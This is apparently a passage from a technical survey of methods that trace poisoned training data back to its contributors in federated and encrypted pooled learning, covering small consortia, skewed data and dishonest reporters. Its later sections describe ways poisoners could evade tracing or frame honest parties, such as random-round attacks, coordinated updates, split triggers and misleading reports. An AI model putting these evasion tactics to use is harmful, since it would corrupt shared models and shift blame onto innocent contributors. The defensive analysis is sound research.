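UTrace's preparation on CIFAR-10 took 374 hours with semi-honest servers and 1,372 hours with malicious ones, about half of Camel's times. UTrace makes 50 passes over the dataset, one for each checkpoint, the same number as Camel. It is faster because it uses last-layer gradients, which only require running the images forwards through the network, while unlearning also has to run backwards to update the model.

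If the total amount of data stays the same, Camel's running time grows with the number of owners, but UTrace's doesn't. At about 70 hours per owner, Camel would take roughly as long as UTrace for five owners and almost four times as long for twenty.

Each investigation then takes 44 to 48 seconds on a local network with semi-honest servers and 187 to 217 seconds with malicious ones. On a simulated long-distance connection, it takes about 105 minutes with semi-honest servers and just over six hours with malicious ones. Camel is faster at this stage because it needs only ten predictions, while UTrace must run the target input through 50 saved models. The difference hardly matters, since an investigation of a poisoned model can take a few hours.

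Calculating the cosines is also slow under MPC, because division and square roots take many rounds of messages. Rose and colleagues combine the two lengths under one square root, so each cosine needs only one such operation. To find the highest scores, the servers have to sort the entire list in encrypted form. If they looked only at the promising examples, which examples they chose would reveal something about the data.

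To reduce the work, the servers can first pick 512 examples per owner by plain multiplication of gradients and calculate exact cosines only for those. This partly brings back the problem that GAS solved, because plain multiplication favours examples with large gradients. The shortcut worked on images but failed to pick out the poisoned examples in the film reviews, where Rose and colleagues had to calculate every cosine. It seems to save only about half a minute on CIFAR-10 with malicious servers, so a cautious consortium could do without it.

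### Fingerprints in protected hardware

Protected hardware avoids most of the overhead of MPC because the processor works on decrypted data at close to normal speed. CalTrain, an earlier system for training on pooled data in such hardware, stores a fingerprint of each training example along with its contributor's identity. The fingerprint is a short list of numbers describing how the trained model represents the example. When the model makes a wrong prediction, the investigator compares the fingerprint of that input with the stored ones to find the closest training examples and their contributors.

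This is similar to comparing the features $h$ and $\hat h$ in UTrace's score, but it needs only the final model. A matching fingerprint shows that the model treats two inputs alike, which is weaker evidence than a gradient showing which way an example pushed the model. An honest hospital's scan may match because it shows a similar patient. An investigator would need to examine the matching examples before blaming anyone, which would reveal individual records. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to avoid this.

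## How accuracy changes when contributors are few, unequal or dissimilar

A real consortium might have five members, one of them ten times as large as another, each with its own patients and equipment. Researchers have mostly tested tracing methods on more uniform groups. The table shows the groups used in the main experiments. FedGT, the group-testing method, looks for malicious clients during training rather than afterward, but its experiments come closest to the conditions in real institutions.

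| Method | Contributors | Malicious contributors | How the data differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLForensics | 100, or 40 on ImageNet-Fruits | 10 to 40 of 100, 8 of 40 | Simulated label skew, and real Twitter users on Sentiment140 |
| UTrace | 10 or 20 | 1 to 4 of 10, 2 to 8 of 20 | Almost identical mixes of labels |
| FedGT | 15 or 30 | up to 5 of 15, 6 of 30 | No skew in most tests, label skew in one, and skin images from different imaging systems in another |

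### How experimenters simulate skew

Jia and colleagues control the skew with one probability, ρ, the chance that a training image goes to the group of clients assigned to its label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each label. At ρ = 0.5, half of the dog images go to the ten clients in the dog group, so each has 250 dog images and about 28 of every other label. At ρ = 0.7, each has 350 dog images and about 17 of every other label, and at ρ = 0.1 it has 50 of every label. Every client has about 500 images at every setting, so this procedure changes the mix of labels but not the amount of data.

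Rose and colleagues draw each owner's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the overall mix. If a label makes up a share $p$ of all the data, its share at a single owner has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\alpha+1}}$$

α is 100 in every experiment. On CIFAR-10, where $p$ is 0.1, each label's share of an owner's data has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so an owner with 5,000 images usually has between 350 and 650 of each label. Its most common label makes up about 15% of its data, compared with 50% for a client at ρ = 0.5. If the X-ray consortium split its scans this way and 30% of them showed nodules, about two-thirds of the hospitals would have nodules in 25% to 35% of their scans. The rates at a cancer centre and a screening clinic would differ much more than that.

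Xhemrishi and colleagues also use a Dirichlet distribution in one test, but they divide each label among the clients instead of drawing a mix of labels for each client. With 15 clients and their lowest setting, α = 0.4, a client gets 333 dog images on average, but about a third of the clients get fewer than 50. The total number of images per client also varies, with a mean of 3,300 and a standard deviation of about 1,500. The same α would produce a different skew in the two studies, so their settings aren't directly comparable.

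### Label skew up to 0.7

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics at ρ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on CIFAR-10 models under the Scaling attack, with 20 of the 100 clients malicious. It made no errors up to 0.5. At 0.7 it missed 3 of the 20 malicious clients, a false negative rate of 15%, and flagged none of the 80 honest ones. They did not test higher values, although their procedure allows ρ up to 1, where each client would have only one label.

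The lack of false accusations is encouraging because greater skew should make honest clients with many examples of the target label look more suspicious. The second score, from the noise image, seems to have kept them from being accused even at 0.7.

The three missed clients can't have formed their own cluster, because a cluster needs at least seven members. They were either outliers that fell above the threshold or members of a cluster with at least four honest clients. Jia and colleagues don't explain these errors. One possible reason is that each malicious client poisons copies of its own images. At 0.7, a malicious client in the truck group mostly trains the model to assign the target label to trucks with the trigger, which may have little effect on a target input that shows a frog.

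Chance may also have contributed. If the method missed 5% of malicious clients on average, it would miss three or more out of 20 about 8% of the time. The sweep is therefore too small to show how quickly accuracy falls as the skew increases.

### Contributors with naturally different data

Sentiment140 is the only dataset in the FLForensics tests where the differences between clients come from real users. Jia and colleagues randomly divided 927 Twitter users, each with at least 50 tweets, into 100 clients. Each client therefore combines about nine users, which evens out some of the differences between clients.

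Even so, FLForensics falsely accused 5 of 240 honest clients on Sentiment140 across its main tests, compared with 1 of 816 on the other four datasets combined. Natural differences between clients may be harder to handle than simulated ones, but there are other possible causes. Sentiment140 was the only text dataset and the only one with two labels, and its model was only 66% accurate even without an attack.

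The skin-image test is more realistic because its clients resemble hospitals. Xhemrishi and colleagues divided 19,759 photographs of skin lesions into six parts by imaging system, then kept halving the largest part until they had 15 clients. The clients differ in size, mix of diagnoses and how their images look. The malicious ones relabelled melanomas as harmless moles. In the fifth round of training, the server used 100 validation images to test eight overlapping groups of four clients for signs of poisoning.

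The group tests gave a wrong result 19.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 5.4% on MNIST, where the data were evenly split. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute many of the errors to honest clients whose unusual data made the model worse, which led the server to treat their groups as poisoned.

The combined error measure for FedGT can be converted into a number of misclassified clients. On the skin images, averaged over runs with up to five malicious clients, the cautious version misclassified about 2.6 of the 15 clients, and the version that tries harder to catch every attacker misclassified about 5.9. A server that never accused anyone would misclassify an average of 2.5 clients if the runs without an attacker count, and 3 if they don't. By this measure the cautious version was hardly better than accusing no one, although the measure counts a missed attacker and a false accusation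 equally.

Both versions reduced the attack's success more than an ideal defence that removed only the malicious clients, because some of the honest clients they mistakenly removed also pushed the model away from "melanoma". Such mistakes may be acceptable during training, but after deployment they would mean blaming an innocent hospital.

In a separate test on the same images, the malicious clients shifted all their labels by one. When there were three or more of them, the less cautious version sometimes made the opposite error: it removed honest clients with typical data and kept training with the unusual ones.

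Xhemrishi and colleagues also tested FedGT on CIFAR-10 with simulated skew (α between 0.4 and 1.0), but reported the attack's success rather than the share of clients correctly identified. With three or five malicious clients, FedGT fell further short of the ideal defence than it did on evenly split data. They think this is because their test assumes that honest clients behave alike.

### From ten owners to twenty

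Rose and colleagues repeated two of their CIFAR-10 attacks with 20 owners instead of ten, keeping the total amount of data and poison the same. They describe the results as similar. The rankings were roughly similar, with UTrace's mAP still above 0.95, but the accusations were not. The table gives the TPR at a threshold meant to keep the FPR at 0.1%, with the same share of malicious owners in both cases.

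| Attack | Malicious share | UTrace, 10 owners | UTrace, 20 owners | Unlearning, 10 owners | Unlearning, 20 owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20% | 99.4% | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | 40% | 95.5% | 43.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 20% | 63.5% | 89.7% | 54.8% | 8.3% |
| | 40% | 24.0% | 60.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

Unlearning did worse on the subpopulation attack because doubling the number of culprits halves the share of the poison that each one holds.

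UTrace got better on the subpopulation attack and worse on BadNets. Rose and colleagues don't explain the difference. One guess is that it arises because UTrace's score averages an owner's 32 most suspicious examples, however many examples the owner has. In the subpopulation attack, all the poisoned images resemble the target input, so even a culprit with 125 of them can supply all 32 examples. An innocent owner with half as much data has fewer images that happen to match, which makes the culprit easier to spot. In BadNets, perhaps only a small fraction of the poisoned images closely resemble any one target input, so a culprit with 312 of them may have too few close matches.

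False accusations also became more common in one case, the subpopulation attack with two culprits, where UTrace's FPR was 0.40%, four times the intended rate. The FPR for unlearning on BadNets with two culprits was 2.4%. With 18 innocent owners, about 7% and 36% of investigations, respectively, would accuse at least one innocent owner if the errors are independent.

### Too few clients to cluster

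FLForensics sets its threshold by comparing clusters, and in the experiments a cluster needed at least seven clients. This causes few problems with 100 clients, because 20 are malicious and there are ten for each label. With 40 clients, each label has only four, too few to form a cluster. Jia and colleagues entered every score twice, which gave each label eight points.

This technique works less well as the number of clients falls. If a cluster needs at least seven members, a consortium of five hospitals can't form one. All five would be outliers, and the threshold, which is calculated from the clusters, would be zero divided by zero. Lowering the minimum to two doesn't help if there is only one culprit, since a single hospital can't form a cluster. If none of the honest hospitals form a cluster with a positive average score, there is still no threshold to compare the culprit with. The main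 tests of FLForensics all had at least eight malicious clients, so they didn't cover the case of a lone culprit.

The investigator could treat each hospital as its own cluster and compare the ratios directly. Suppose the scores $(s, s')$, for the target input and the noise image, are as follows:

| Hospital | $s$ | $s'$ | Ratio $s'/s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (malicious) | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Screening clinic | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
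| H (honest) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Two others | −1 | −1 | not used |

The positive scores add up to 13.4 for $s$ and 7.1 for $s'$, so the threshold is 0.53. The server clears the clinic and correctly accuses G, but it also accuses H, whose score is close to zero and probably positive by chance. In a large federation, H would usually be in a cluster with other ordinary clients, and the server would clear it because the cluster's average score would be negative.

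With only five hospitals, retraining is a realistic alternative. There are 15 possible groups of one or two culprits, so the investigator can retrain the model without each group in turn.

### Rankings and accusations among a handful of parties

If $n$ contributors are alike and none of them is guilty, each one ranks first with probability $1/n$. In a consortium of five, an innocent hospital has a 20% chance of ranking first whenever the model makes an ordinary mistake. In a federation of 100 clients, the chance is 1%, so ranking first is much weaker evidence of guilt in a small group.

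More target inputs can strengthen the evidence. With five similar hospitals and no culprit, the chance that the same hospital ranks first on three unrelated inputs is 1 in 25, compared with 1 in 10,000 for 100 clients. These figures assume that the results are independent, but a hospital with unusual data could rank first every time for the same innocent reason.

Small groups also make it harder to measure how far a score stands out. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations above the average. Suppose one of $n$ parties scores $a$ and all the others score 0. The average is $a/n$ and the standard deviation is $a\sqrt{n-1}/n$, so the culprit's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is

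$$\frac{a - a/n}{a\sqrt{n-1}/n} = \sqrt{n-1}$$

A rule that flags parties scoring more than three standard deviations above the mean can never flag anyone in a consortium of ten or fewer. When the mean and standard deviation are computed over all $n$ parties, no score can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 2 for five parties and 3 for ten. If $m$ culprits have the same score, the limit falls to $\sqrt{(n-m)/m}$, or about 1.2 for four culprits among ten parties. Measuring distances from the median avoids this problem if most parties are honest. But if only four parties are honest, an investigator has little data from which to estimate how much honest scores normally vary.

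Having fewer parties lowers the chance of accusing an innocent one. If each innocent party has the same chance $f$ of being falsely accused and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $h$ innocent parties is accused is $1 - (1 - f)^h$. The table shows this chance for three error rates from the experiments: UTrace's target of 0.1%, about 2.5% for unlearning on BadNets with one culprit, and 12.5% for the one-score version of FLForensics on CIFAR-10 under the Scaling attack.

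| Chance per innocent party | 4 innocent | 9 innocent | 19 innocent | 99 innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 20% | 38% | 92% |
| 12.5% | 41% | 70% | 92% | over 99% |

If one of ten hospitals is malicious and the method has a 12.5% chance of wrongly accusing each of the others, 70% of investigations would accuse someone innocent. The method would accuse an average of 1.1 innocent hospitals per investigation, so more than half of its accusations would be false even if it always caught the culprit. If it always caught the culprit and the error rate were 0.1%, over 99% of its accusations would be correct.

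The independence assumption matters here because the one-score version's ten false accusations probably all fell on label-rich clients. Its error rate may have been close to 100% for them and zero for everyone else. If so, a consortium with a screening clinic would almost always accuse the clinic, while one without any label-rich member would rarely accuse anyone innocent.

Even if a method accuses none of 80 honest clients in an experiment, its true false-accusation rate could be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a ten-hospital consortium with one culprit would have a 29% chance of at least one false accusation. FLForensics falsely accused 6 of 1,056 honest clients overall, a rate that would give the same consortium a chance of about 5%. Its rate on Sentiment140 alone would give about 17%.

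### Thresholds that assume similar owners

UTrace's threshold comes from models trained on clean data, and its false-positive rate of 0.1% holds only if the owners in those runs differ as much as the real ones do. Suppose innocent hospitals with similar data have an average score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores follow a bell curve, only 0.1% of them will be above 0.562, so the consortium sets its threshold there. If the real hospitals are less alike and the standard deviation is 0.05, about 11% of innocent hospitals will exceed the threshold. With nine innocent hospitals, the chance of at least one false accusation rises from 0.9% to 64%.

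Setting a better threshold would require clean runs that reproduce the differences between the real hospitals, which is difficult in pooled private training because nobody can see the data. A consortium could split a public dataset unevenly, but it would have to guess how uneven to make it. Rose and colleagues used α = 100 throughout, so their results don't show how quickly UTrace's error rate grows as owners become less alike.

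Estimating a rate as low as 0.1% also takes many harmless cases. With five owners, an investigator needs 200 ordinary mistakes to get 1,000 scores, and only one of those scores would be expected to exceed the right threshold. Scores from the same model are related, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent scores.

An investigator could instead compare each hospital's score for the target input with that hospital's own scores for ordinary mistakes. The deployed model will have made many such mistakes with the same wrong label. If hospital G's score for the target input is higher than its scores for all 200 of these, that score is unusual for G, even if G's data are unlike any other hospital's. The number of hospitals limits a ranking but not this comparison. However, if the attack caused some of the supposedly ordinary mistakes, G's own poison would raise the scores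 used as its baseline. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Rose and colleagues tested this approach, although FLForensics' second score serves a similar purpose.

### The only hospital with a rare disease

Suppose hospital R is the only one with scans of sarcoidosis, a rare lung disease, and a model that nobody has poisoned wrongly gives this label to a scan of something else. If the investigator retrains without R, the new model never learns the label and can't repeat the mistake, so R looks guilty. Retraining with more random seeds gives the same result. Approximate unlearning also weakens the label and makes R look responsible.

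UTrace has the same problem. Examples with the same label as the wrong answer usually get the highest scores, and only R can have examples labeled "sarcoidosis", so R would probably rank first. Only a well-chosen threshold could then prevent an accusation against R. FLForensics handles this case better because R pushes the noise image towards "sarcoidosis" too, so R's ratio is high.

If hospital G had planted a backdoor with the label "sarcoidosis", retraining would correctly identify G as the source. The mistake would disappear if the model were retrained without G but remain if it were retrained without R, because G's poisoned scans would still connect the trigger to the label.

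A specialist can also look less suspicious than other hospitals if its correct labels contradict the attack. Suppose the training data include 140 scans of a rare type. Sixty are correctly labelled "nodule", including 30 from hospital S, and the other 80 were added by G and labelled "clear". In the simplified analysis by Rose and colleagues, the model labels such a scan "clear" with probability 80/140, or 0.57. Unlearning S relabels half of its 30 scans "clear", which raises the probability to 95/140, or 0.68. Unlearning G lowers it to 40/140, or 0.29. S therefore gets a negative influence score and G a positive one.

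### A scanner that leaves a mark

Differences in equipment can lead to a false accusation that no scoring method can avoid. Suppose an honest screening clinic's scanner prints a small white marker in the corner of every image. Nearly all of the clinic's patients are healthy, so the model learns to associate the marker with "clear". Later, someone submits a scan that shows a nodule and has a similar marker, and the model calls it "clear".

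The clinic's data caused this mistake. Retraining without the clinic corrects it, and unlearning reduces the model's confidence in the wrong answer. In UTrace, the clinic's scans match the target input because they have the same marker and label. FLForensics' second score doesn't distinguish the clinic from an attacker either. The noise image has no marker, so the clinic seems to push the target input much more than the noise image. It would look less guilty only if its many "clear" scans also pushed the noise image strongly towards "clear".

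Unlike an attacker, this clinic has correct labels. A score can't establish this, so someone has to look at the clinic's scans or ask about its equipment. Under MPC, the consortium would need the clinic's consent to look at the scans, or a rule that the members agreed on before training.

### Very large and very small contributors

Even among equal parties, leaving one out has a greater effect in a small group, because it removes 20% of the data when there are five hospitals but only 1% when there are 100 clients. If one of the five hospitals has half of all the scans, the model trained without it will be much weaker and will classify many borderline scans differently for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Unlearning has the same problem, because it would replace the labels on half of the training set.

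UTrace also tends to give higher scores to hospitals with more data, because they are more likely to have 32 scans that happen to resemble the target input. If the scores of clean scans follow a bell curve centred on zero, and an innocent hospital with 5,000 scans gets a final score of 0.50, then an innocent hospital with 50,000 scans would get 0.62 and one with 500 would get 0.35.

In the earlier example, hospital G had 5,000 scans, 5 of them poisoned, and scored 0.56. The innocent hospital with 50,000 scans would rank above it. If a hospital with only 500 scans held the 5 poisoned ones, it would score about 0.44, less than the score of an innocent hospital of average size. Choosing $k$ as a fixed share of each owner's data would remove most of small culprits' advantage, but a large culprit could then hide a few poisoned scans among many clean ones.

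FLForensics, by Jia and colleagues, rescales every update to the same length, regardless of how much data the client has. A clinic with 50 scans therefore counts as much as a hospital with 50,000, although updates from so few scans vary more by chance. Their image experiments gave each client about the same amount of data, so they don't show how much this affects accuracy.

### Asking other parties to confirm a suspicion

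Most methods score a party from a single point of view, and comparing several can help clear an honest outlier. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in ARGUS, a defence for decentralised learning, where participants exchange models directly with a few neighbours instead of through a server. ARGUS works during training, but its way of handling unusual participants could also be useful after deployment.

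Each participant searches for a small patch that makes a neighbour's model give different images the same label, since such a patch may be a backdoor trigger. However, a participant whose data mostly have one label produces a model that leans towards that label, so its neighbours may find a patch that seems to work even though there is no backdoor. With this check alone, participants rejected so many honest models that accuracy fell sharply as the data became more skewed.

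In ARGUS, a participant therefore asks the suspect's other neighbours which patches they found. If the model has a real backdoor, the neighbours tend to find similar patches in the same place, because they are all recovering the same trigger. If the suspect is honest, the patches look random and differ between neighbours. The participant rejects the model only if at least κ others found a similar patch.

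Biswas and colleagues set the similarity threshold by simulating pairs of random patches, so they don't need clean training runs. In their tests, which included a network of 16 participants, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from over 70% to below 7%. Accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that of an ideal defence given the attackers' identities.

An investigator with stored models could use the same approach by having several hospitals each search the suspect's model for a trigger, then checking whether the patches they find match each other and appear in the target input. The method is designed for small patches, so it would be of little use against attacks without a trigger. It also would not clear the clinic with the marker, since every hospital would find the same white square.

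It also needs enough honest hospitals. Suppose five hospitals all exchange models and two of them, G and H, are malicious. When an honest hospital suspects G, only the other two honest hospitals will confirm it, so κ can be at most 2. But G and H could confirm a false suspicion against an honest hospital, so κ must be at least 3. No value of κ meets both conditions. If only one of the five were malicious, κ could be 2 or 3.

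## When the attack is irregular, stealthy or meant to blame someone else

In the main FLForensics tests, the malicious clients poisoned every round and the wrong answer that started the investigation was genuine. In practice, attackers may poison only some rounds, split the work among accomplices or damage the model in general, and the person who reports a wrong answer may want someone else to take the blame.

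### Attacks that vary from round to round

Jia and colleagues changed one feature of the Scaling attack at a time and reran FLForensics. They used CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients among 100 and 150 of the 1,500 rounds stored. In some tests, the malicious clients attacked only every second, fifth or tenth round and trained on clean data in between. In others, each malicious client attacked with a fixed probability in each round. The remaining tests changed the trigger's position, size or colour. The table lists the results in order of attack success, with error rates converted into numbers of clients.

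| Attack | ASR | Malicious clients missed (of 20) | Honest clients accused (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black trigger | 0% | 20 | 10 |
| White 2×2 square | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |
| Trigger at a random place in each image | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| Every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
| White 3×3 square | 14.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger in upper left corner | 16.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% chance in each round | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
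| White 5×5 square | 27.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger recoloured | 30.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% chance in each round | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% chance in each round | 61.2% | 1 | 0 |
| Every round (standard attack) | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| White 10×10 square | 68.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Every fifth round | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Every second round | 73.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger in lower left corner | 86.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger in lower right corner | 88.4% | 0 | 0 |
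| Trigger recoloured | 100% | 0 | 0 |

FLForensics found every malicious client when they all attacked every fifth round, but missed 35% of them when each had a 20% chance of attacking in any round, even though each client attacks equally often on average in both cases. Part of the difference is coordination. When all 20 malicious clients attack in the same round, they supply a fifth of the average model update. With a 20% chance each, only about four of them attack in a typical round.

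The random attacks also leave a mix of poisoned and honest updates in the record. In the earlier example, the malicious hospitals scored 8 on the target input and ordinary honest hospitals scored −1. A hospital that poisoned a fifth of the stored rounds and behaved honestly in the rest would score about 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, only just above zero, where the server stops treating a cluster as suspicious. The number of poisoned updates would also vary by chance, averaging about 30 of the 150 stored for each culprit with a standard deviation of 5, so some culprits would look much more honest than others.

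### Whether evasion costs the attacker success

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that evades FLForensics becomes weak or useless, but the tests only partly support this.

FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients in two attacks, but these don't count as evasion because they failed to install a backdoor, so nobody would have had a wrong answer to investigate. They do show that the accusation step can accuse honest clients, ten in this case, when given an input that no attack affected. When the malicious clients attacked every tenth round, FLForensics caught all 20 of them but also accused ten honest clients. Jia and colleagues describe this result as a failure to detect the malicious clients and attribute it to the weak attack, but the only errors were the false accusations.

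Among the attacks that had some effect, an attack's success rate (ASR) doesn't predict very well whether the culprits are identified. FLForensics made no errors against attacks with an ASR of 14%, 16%, 28% and 31%, but it missed two culprits when the ASR was 55%. It missed culprits in four attacks with an ASR above 1%, all of which involved chance in either the timing or the trigger's position. An attacker who poisons at random loses success gradually. As the chance of attacking fell from 100% to 20%, the ASR fell from 68% to 20%, and the number of missed culprits rose from none to seven.

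The harm from a 20% ASR depends on how the model is used. Jia and colleagues consider an attack with that rate less effective, but a hospital would hardly accept a model that misses one in five nodules whenever a white square is present. In a similar case from the main experiments, the Edge attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 17%, or about 34% when the server used Trim, and FLForensics missed two of the 20 malicious clients in both settings.

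The theorems don't cover a client that sometimes trains honestly, because they assume that malicious updates push harder towards the wrong answer in every stored round. Jia and colleagues say only that such attacks "may" be less effective. Their experiments cover one dataset and one basic attack, and each row of results probably comes from a single run. Seven misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 15% to 59%, even if the clients' results are independent. The experiments also don't include an attacker who designs updates to lower the two scores.

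Changing only the size of the updates doesn't seem to help an attacker. Jia and colleagues multiplied the malicious updates by factors from 0.5 to 40, and FLForensics made no errors at any setting. This is expected because it rescales every update before scoring.

### Choosing the stored rounds at random

The server in these tests stored every tenth round, and the clients attacked every second, fifth or tenth round. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10, either all 150 stored rounds contained an attack or none did. Jia and colleagues don't state which rounds the attackers used, but FLForensics found all 20 culprits each time, so the stored rounds almost certainly all contained attacks. The server would then have stored as many attacked rounds as if the clients had attacked in every round.

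If the attacks had fallen between the stored rounds, the record would have contained only honest updates from the attackers. Attacking every fifth round was as successful as the standard attack, so the attackers would have lost no effectiveness. The supposed dilemma therefore depends on attackers not knowing which rounds the server stores.

The server can protect this information by deciding privately and at random, after each round's updates arrive, whether to store them. If it stores a tenth of the 1,500 rounds, a client that attacks every fifth round will usually have between 20 and 40 poisoned updates on record. That evidence may not be enough to identify the client, because most of its stored updates would be honest. Jia and colleagues didn't test random storage.

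Short attacks remain a problem. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews backdoor attacks by groups of clients and reruns several of them. In one test, clients enlarged their updates and sent between one and four malicious updates in total. The ASR was between 90% and 98% straight after the last one. A server that stores updates from a random tenth of the rounds would have at least one of four such updates only 34% of the time.

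Keeping every round removes this risk. For the small CIFAR-10 model, this would take about 150 GB instead of 15 GB, which a data centre can easily store. For large models, the server would have to accept some risk or ask clients to train only a small add-on. Pooled private training is less vulnerable to this problem because the owners hand over their data before training and can't change it from round to round.

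### Colluding clients

Accomplices can make the scores of individual clients misleading, just as accomplices with the same poison can hide one another from leave-one-party-out retraining. Lian and colleagues describe attacks in which the malicious clients shrink or rotate their updates while keeping the sum the same, so the shared model still learns the backdoor. Suppose the gradient on the target input is (−2, 1) and two accomplices send (0.3, 0.1) each. Before any rescaling, both score 0.5. If one sends (0.6, 0) and the other (0, 0.2), the sum is unchanged, but their scores are 1.2 and −0.2, and the second accomplice looks innocent. Clients can also split a trigger, so that each teaches the model one piece of it. In Lian and colleagues' tests, models trained this way responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the whole trigger. A target input that carries one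 piece might therefore incriminate only the client that taught that piece. Adding attackers raised the ASR in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting, which gives attackers good reason to work in groups. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers made much less difference. Neither Lian and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against updates coordinated to preserve their sum.

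### Untargeted poisoning

An untargeted attack has no target label or chosen inputs, so the investigator has no useful starting point. Jia and colleagues gave FLForensics a misclassified input from such an attack and an ordinary non-target input, and it could not identify the malicious clients. The paper reports no error rates. The attack affects both inputs, so comparing them reveals nothing. The check for ordinary mistakes would probably also dismiss the misclassification as an ordinary mistake, because it relies on the same comparison.

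Suppose one hospital shuffles the labels on its scans and the shared model's error rate rises from 10% to 30%. At least a third of the wrong answers would probably have occurred anyway, and they look no different from the rest. The shuffled labels push the model towards "clear" on some scans and "nodule" on others. When the model wrongly calls a scan "clear", the hospital's push on that scan may be weak or even in the opposite direction, while an honest screening clinic pushes strongly towards "clear". Testing more scans of the same kind doesn't help, because the clinic will still score higher as the suspected source of the errors.

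UTrace's threat model also assumes an attacker who wants the model to output a specific wrong label. The clean-label attacks described earlier are harder to trace than ordinary backdoors, but they still have a target label, so the investigator at least knows which wrong label to explain.

A better test for untargeted poisoning would use many inputs with known correct labels. The server could calculate which clients' updates raised the average loss on those inputs, or the consortium could retrain without each party in turn and compare overall accuracy. Both methods need clean data that the parties trust. They would also tend to implicate honest hospitals with unusual patients, whose data can make the shared model worse for everyone else. FedGT's group tests had this problem on the skin images.

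### Dishonest reports

The report of a wrong answer is the central evidence in an investigation, and whoever files it chooses the input. In the setting Jia and colleagues describe, the reporter can be a client, and therefore an attacker.

A dishonest reporter might lie about the correct label. If the model correctly labels a healthy scan "clear" and the reporter insists that it shows a nodule, the investigator will look for whoever trained the model to answer "clear". Hospitals with many healthy scans will then score highly, even though they trained the model correctly. An independent radiologist can prevent this by reading the scan before anyone calculates a score.

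Real mistakes are harder to screen out because every model makes them. Suppose a reporter submits 200 ordinary errors, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting a particular innocent hospital accused. If the errors are independent, that hospital has an 18% chance of being accused at least once. With nine innocent hospitals, the chance that at least one is accused is 83%. To keep each hospital's risk at 0.1% over all 200 reports, the consortium would need a false-positive rate of 0.0005% per report, which is far too low to measure on a few clean models. The check in FLForensics let through 2% of randomly chosen ordinary errors, or about four out of 200, and a reporter who picks suspicious-looking errors could get more through.

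The reporter could also create an adversarial example by making small changes to an image until the model gives the wrong label, without any poisoning. A tracing method would still give some contributor the highest score. Under UTrace, this would tend to be a contributor whose scans resemble the submitted one and have the same label, so the reporter may be able to choose whom to blame. Jia and colleagues leave the security of FLForensics against such inputs to future work.

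Rose and colleagues assume that reporters are honest, but they note that a malicious one could overload the tracing service or incriminate a data owner. They suggest adding cryptographic commitments like those in Arc. With each prediction, Arc gives the user a receipt that ties together the input, the answer, the model and the training data, and the user must present this receipt to start an audit. Lycklama and colleagues restrict audits to real predictions mainly so that invented requests can't extract private information, but the restriction also stops a reporter from making up a wrong answer or altering the input afterwards. It can't stop someone who submits a misleading input from the start, because the receipt for that prediction is valid.

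Further checks can expose a misleading input. A backdoor trigger should work on other images too, so an investigator can copy the suspicious mark onto fresh scans and see whether the model calls them "clear". Changes designed for one image usually don't have the same effect on others. This test doesn't help with attacks that have no trigger. A small consortium can also retrain without the accused party. If the mistake remains, the accusation loses its main support, although an accomplice could also have kept the mistake in the model.

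### Manipulating the scores

Researchers have studied manipulation of influence scores mostly because some data markets could use the scores to set providers' pay. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested attacks by providers who wanted to be paid more. One attack used knowledge of the data distribution and raised their payment by at least 200%. Another exploited the tendency of unusual examples to receive high scores and raised it by 185% to 643%. But these providers raised their own scores, whereas a poisoner would want to lower theirs. To frame someone else, a contributor would have to raise another party's score without controlling that party's data, which Wang and colleagues didn't attempt.

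The party that trains the model has more power. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that this party can produce a model with nearly the same test accuracy as an honest one but with influence scores of its choosing. The study uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of training examples differently from FLForensics and UTrace, so its results may not apply directly to those methods. The concern still applies to federated learning, where one server runs the training and holds all the evidence. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised this server.

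Digital signatures would reduce how much the clients have to trust the server. If each client signs every update together with the round number and a fingerprint of the shared model it received, the server can't later insert a forged update into the record or move a real one to a different round. The signature also prevents a guilty client from denying that it sent the update. The server could still leave out rounds that would help clear a client, so each client should keep its own signed copies.

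## Repairing the model once a party has been identified

Expelling hospital G once it has been identified prevents it from sending more poisoned updates, but its earlier updates are already part of the model's parameters, and the other hospitals have trained on top of them. The most reliable repair is to train a new model from the start without the accused hospital. Because the new model contains nothing from that hospital, researchers judge repairs that take less computation by how closely their results match it.

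### Training again without the accused

Jia and colleagues repaired a model by retraining it without the clients that FLForensics had correctly identified as malicious. They used the CIFAR-10 model from the Edge attack, where FLForensics missed 2 of 20 malicious clients, the most in any of the main tests. Retraining with those two and the 80 honest clients reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy on ordinary images from 81.9% to 82.8%. The same kind of model trained without any attack had reached 83.7%. Jia and colleagues chose this case as the one with the highest false negative rate (10%), although FLForensics missed one of eight malicious clients on ImageNet-Fruits, a rate of 12.5%.

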